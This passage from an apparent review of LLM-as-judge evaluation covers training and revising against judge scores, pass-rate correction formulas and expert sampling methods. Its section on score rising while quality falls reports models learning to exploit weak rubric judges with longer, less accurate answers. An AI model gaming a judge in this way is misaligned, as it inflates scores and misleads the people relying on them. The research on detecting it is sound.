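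The attorney's scores don't show whether an attorney would rate an application higher after the judge's feedback, because they compare different drafts rather than the same application before and after revision. The judge used the same checklist to write the feedback and score the result, so the drafting model was revising toward the criteria used to score it. Any gains on claim strength or prosecution resilience would be especially doubtful. Koike-Akino and colleagues draw the same distinction and don't claim that the revised drafts are better by professional standards.

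Attorneys could settle this by scoring the first and last drafts without knowing which is which, but nine inventions would probably be too few. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), models revised answers using critiques from subject experts. When experts chose a revised answer as the best, they thought it needed no further work 52% of the time, compared with 42% when they chose the original. Even this difference could be due to chance.

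### Experts' ratings after training against a judge

Developers can also use a judge's scores to train the writing model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A systematic error by the judge then affects everything the model writes.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, provide the best evidence that training with judge scores can improve quality as experts see it. They trained Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, to write research plans. The judge, an unchanged copy of the same model, checked each plan against ten requirements taken from a published paper. For 100 research goals, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models, with three experts for each goal.

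The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and their average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They usually found its plans more thorough and closer to the stated requirements. But its plans won only 44% of comparisons on how clear they were to carry out and 36% on feasibility.

The training judge did not detect this loss of feasibility. Its scores for cost and effort efficiency rose during training, while those from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), fell. Claude's overall scores also stopped rising after about 120 training steps, but the training judge's continued to rise. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They had also limited plans to 750 words, because early versions had grown much longer. Without these two precautions, the experts might have judged the plans less favourably.

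Training can work even when judges don't agree closely with experts on every item. When a panel of three frontier models graded plans by the experts' guidelines, its kappa with the experts was only 0.297. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of plans, but consistent errors, such as rewarding needless complexity, do not.

Few other studies compare expert ratings before and after training or revision. In a blind test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), human evaluators preferred a trained model's reports to those of another trained model, but the test did not compare them with reports from the same model before training. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise 30 machine-learning papers, most of them rejected by a conference, using advice from an AI reviewer. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also gave the later versions higher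 scores. This makes it less likely that the system had only learned to raise one reviewer's scores, though two AI reviewers can share a bias. The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying ideas.

Judges' preferences can also conflict with expert practice from the start. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers written by skilled humans with versions written by GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Judges that compared the texts directly preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, and judges with a standard rubric scored it higher every time. Training a model to satisfy these judges would move it further from the expert writing. Rubrics fitted to expert-written examples reversed the result on papers not used in the fitting.

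### When the score rises and quality falls

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of the training judge made a large difference. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini (2024) as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B (2025). They then counted how many of the rubric items that the judge had just started to mark as met were ones that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

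With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an item with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. A judge would be prone to the same mistake on a safety rubric item such as "each hazard has a safeguard and a test".

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not fully solve the problem. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

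*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this effect to the way rubrics add up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, grade its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubric items like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

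| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of items that must all hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Making answers 42% shorter did not restore appropriateness, so length alone can't explain the drop. Grouping the items has a similar effect to the decisive items in a safety rubric, because a model can't make up for a missing essential by adding minor advice within the same group. But the untrained model still had the highest appropriateness, and no clinicians graded the answers. The problem also depends on the task, since judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained model on creative and professional writing.

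The researchers detected the faulty incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A team that plans to use a judge's scores to revise patent drafts could run the same check by adding an irrelevant feature to some drafts and removing an essential connection from others.

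If the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores grows during training, this suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a constant bias shifts a judge's scores up or down but can't make them rise while a stronger judge's scores fall. In a small example from *Autorubric*, the number of perfect answers to 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30 according to the training judge, Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 25 to 26 according to GPT-5.4-mini. However, GPT-5.4-mini scored newly generated answers, so some of the difference may be chance.

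### Correcting a pass rate

When the aim is to measure quality, experts can grade a small sample, and a formula can then correct the judge's score for all the documents. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge's observed pass rate has two sources:

observed = true × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − true) × false acceptance

False rejection is the share of good items that the judge fails, and false acceptance is the share of bad items that it passes. Solving for the true pass rate gives:

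true = (observed − false acceptance) / (1 − false acceptance − false rejection)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of items and has the error rates Zhu measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, which are 10.4% false acceptance and 0.1% false rejection. The corrected pass rate is (0.80 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104 − 0.001) = 0.696 / 0.895, or about 77.8%.

The correction is larger when more items are bad. With a true pass rate of 20%, the same judge would report about 28%. If the error rates are the same for every system, the formula improves the measurement but never changes the ranking.

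Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. That uncertainty can be large. If experts find 25 bad items in their sample and the judge accepted three of them, the estimated false acceptance rate is 12%, but its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 30%. The corrected pass rate in the example could therefore be from about 72% to 79%, even if everything else were known exactly. If 22% of items are bad, experts would have to grade more than 110 items to find 25 bad ones.

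Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever kind of item adds most to the uncertainty. Under their rule, a team would label about two and a half times as many bad items as good ones for this judge. The team could create bad items by planting faults in sound documents, but planted faults may be easier for the judge to catch than natural ones.

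The correction isn't always worth the effort, because the experts could instead estimate the pass rate directly from their own sample. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad documents and can grade an unlimited number of them, it must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the experts' sample alone, according to the formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues. At 90% accuracy, such a judge helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%, and many collections of competent drafts have a higher pass rate than that.

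A judge with unequal error rates can do better. In the worked example, adding the judge's verdicts to the experts' labels would make the estimate about 2.5 times as precise as the labels alone. Results also vary by task. On chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini (2025) was accurate enough to do so on another set of chat answers.

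### When error rates change

The formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new documents as on the sample. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge passed 62.1% of the answers to questions about statutes, while people accepted 72.0%. The judge's figure was lower because it wrongly rejected 15% of good answers and accepted only about 3% of bad ones. With these error rates, the formula recovers the 72.0%. With the rates from Zhu's science answers, it gives 57.8%, which is further from 72.0% than the uncorrected score.

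Error rates can also depend on which system wrote the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead, percentage points |
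|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Correction with expert labels for each model | +14.9 |

The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones than the other model's. Applying the same error rates to both models made the wrong ranking look even more certain. The size of the distortion depends on the formula's denominator, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. When a judge is barely better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

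The last row uses a method called PPI++, which starts from the expert-graded sample of each system's own documents:

estimate = experts' pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all documents − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose the experts pass 75% of the sample, and the judge passes 79% of the sample and 80% of all the documents. The estimate is then 75 + λ(80 − 79), which is 76% when λ = 1. The weight λ is smaller when the judge is less informative. For a useless judge it is near zero, so the estimate stays close to the experts' 75%.

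Fiedler prefers PPI++ for comparing systems, while Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that it is biased when the expert-graded sample has a different true pass rate from the documents being evaluated. Both are right, and the choice of method depends on the sample. If the sample is old and has a different mix of good and bad documents, the Rogan–Gladen formula is the better choice, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. If experts can grade a fresh random sample from each system, PPI++ is safer because it doesn't rely on error rates measured on other documents.

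Fiedler also asks researchers to report whether they corrected their scores, which systems' outputs the experts labelled, both error rates, and how much those rates differ between systems, with confidence intervals. If the judge is poor or the rates differ, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula. Calibrating separately for different kinds of item can help, but *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that this may not protect groups that are missing from the calibration data.

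Revising against a judge can also break the assumption, because it favours content that the judge wrongly accepts. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrongly credited items grew during training. It showed no upward trend with the stronger judge. Error rates measured on the first drafts could therefore be wrong for the final ones, and experts would need to grade a new sample after revision to check.

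### Choosing which items experts should grade

Since expert labels are expensive, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, published in June 2026, looked for a better way to choose the items than picking them at random. Their method estimates how closely a judge agrees with experts on a whole dataset:

1. The judge and several other models score every item, which costs little.
2. A program calculates the judge's average agreement with the other models over the whole dataset.
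3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the experts can afford to grade, and calculates the same agreement within each.
4. The experts grade the subset whose figure is closest to the one for the whole dataset.
5. The judge's agreement with the experts on that subset is the estimate.

For example, if the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 over all items and 0.52, 0.69 and 0.81 in three of the subsets, the program would choose the subset with 0.69, the closest to 0.70. The reasoning is that a subset with typical agreement between models probably also has typical agreement between the judge and people.

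Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 15 sets of human ratings from four datasets, including SummEval and two medical ones, and let the experts grade 5 to 50 of 300 items. The average error of the estimate was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the same accuracy required 32.5% fewer human labels. In one medical example, the method needed 25 labels instead of 50, which would save about $1,042 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

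These are averages over many repetitions, but a team normally selects its sample only once. Metric Match had the lower average error in 83.8% of the comparisons between methods, but it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. Its advantage was largest with very few labels. With 50 labels, random selection was roughly as likely as Metric Match to do better in a single trial.

Metric Match is also narrower in scope than the correction formulas, because it estimates only how well a judge's scores track the experts' scores. Unell and colleagues did not test whether the items it chooses give accurate rates of false acceptance and false rejection, so a random sample is safer for estimating those rates. The method also relies on the other models' scores to identify typical items. If all of those models overlook swapped connections in patent claims, the program may include too few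 of those claims in the experts' sample.
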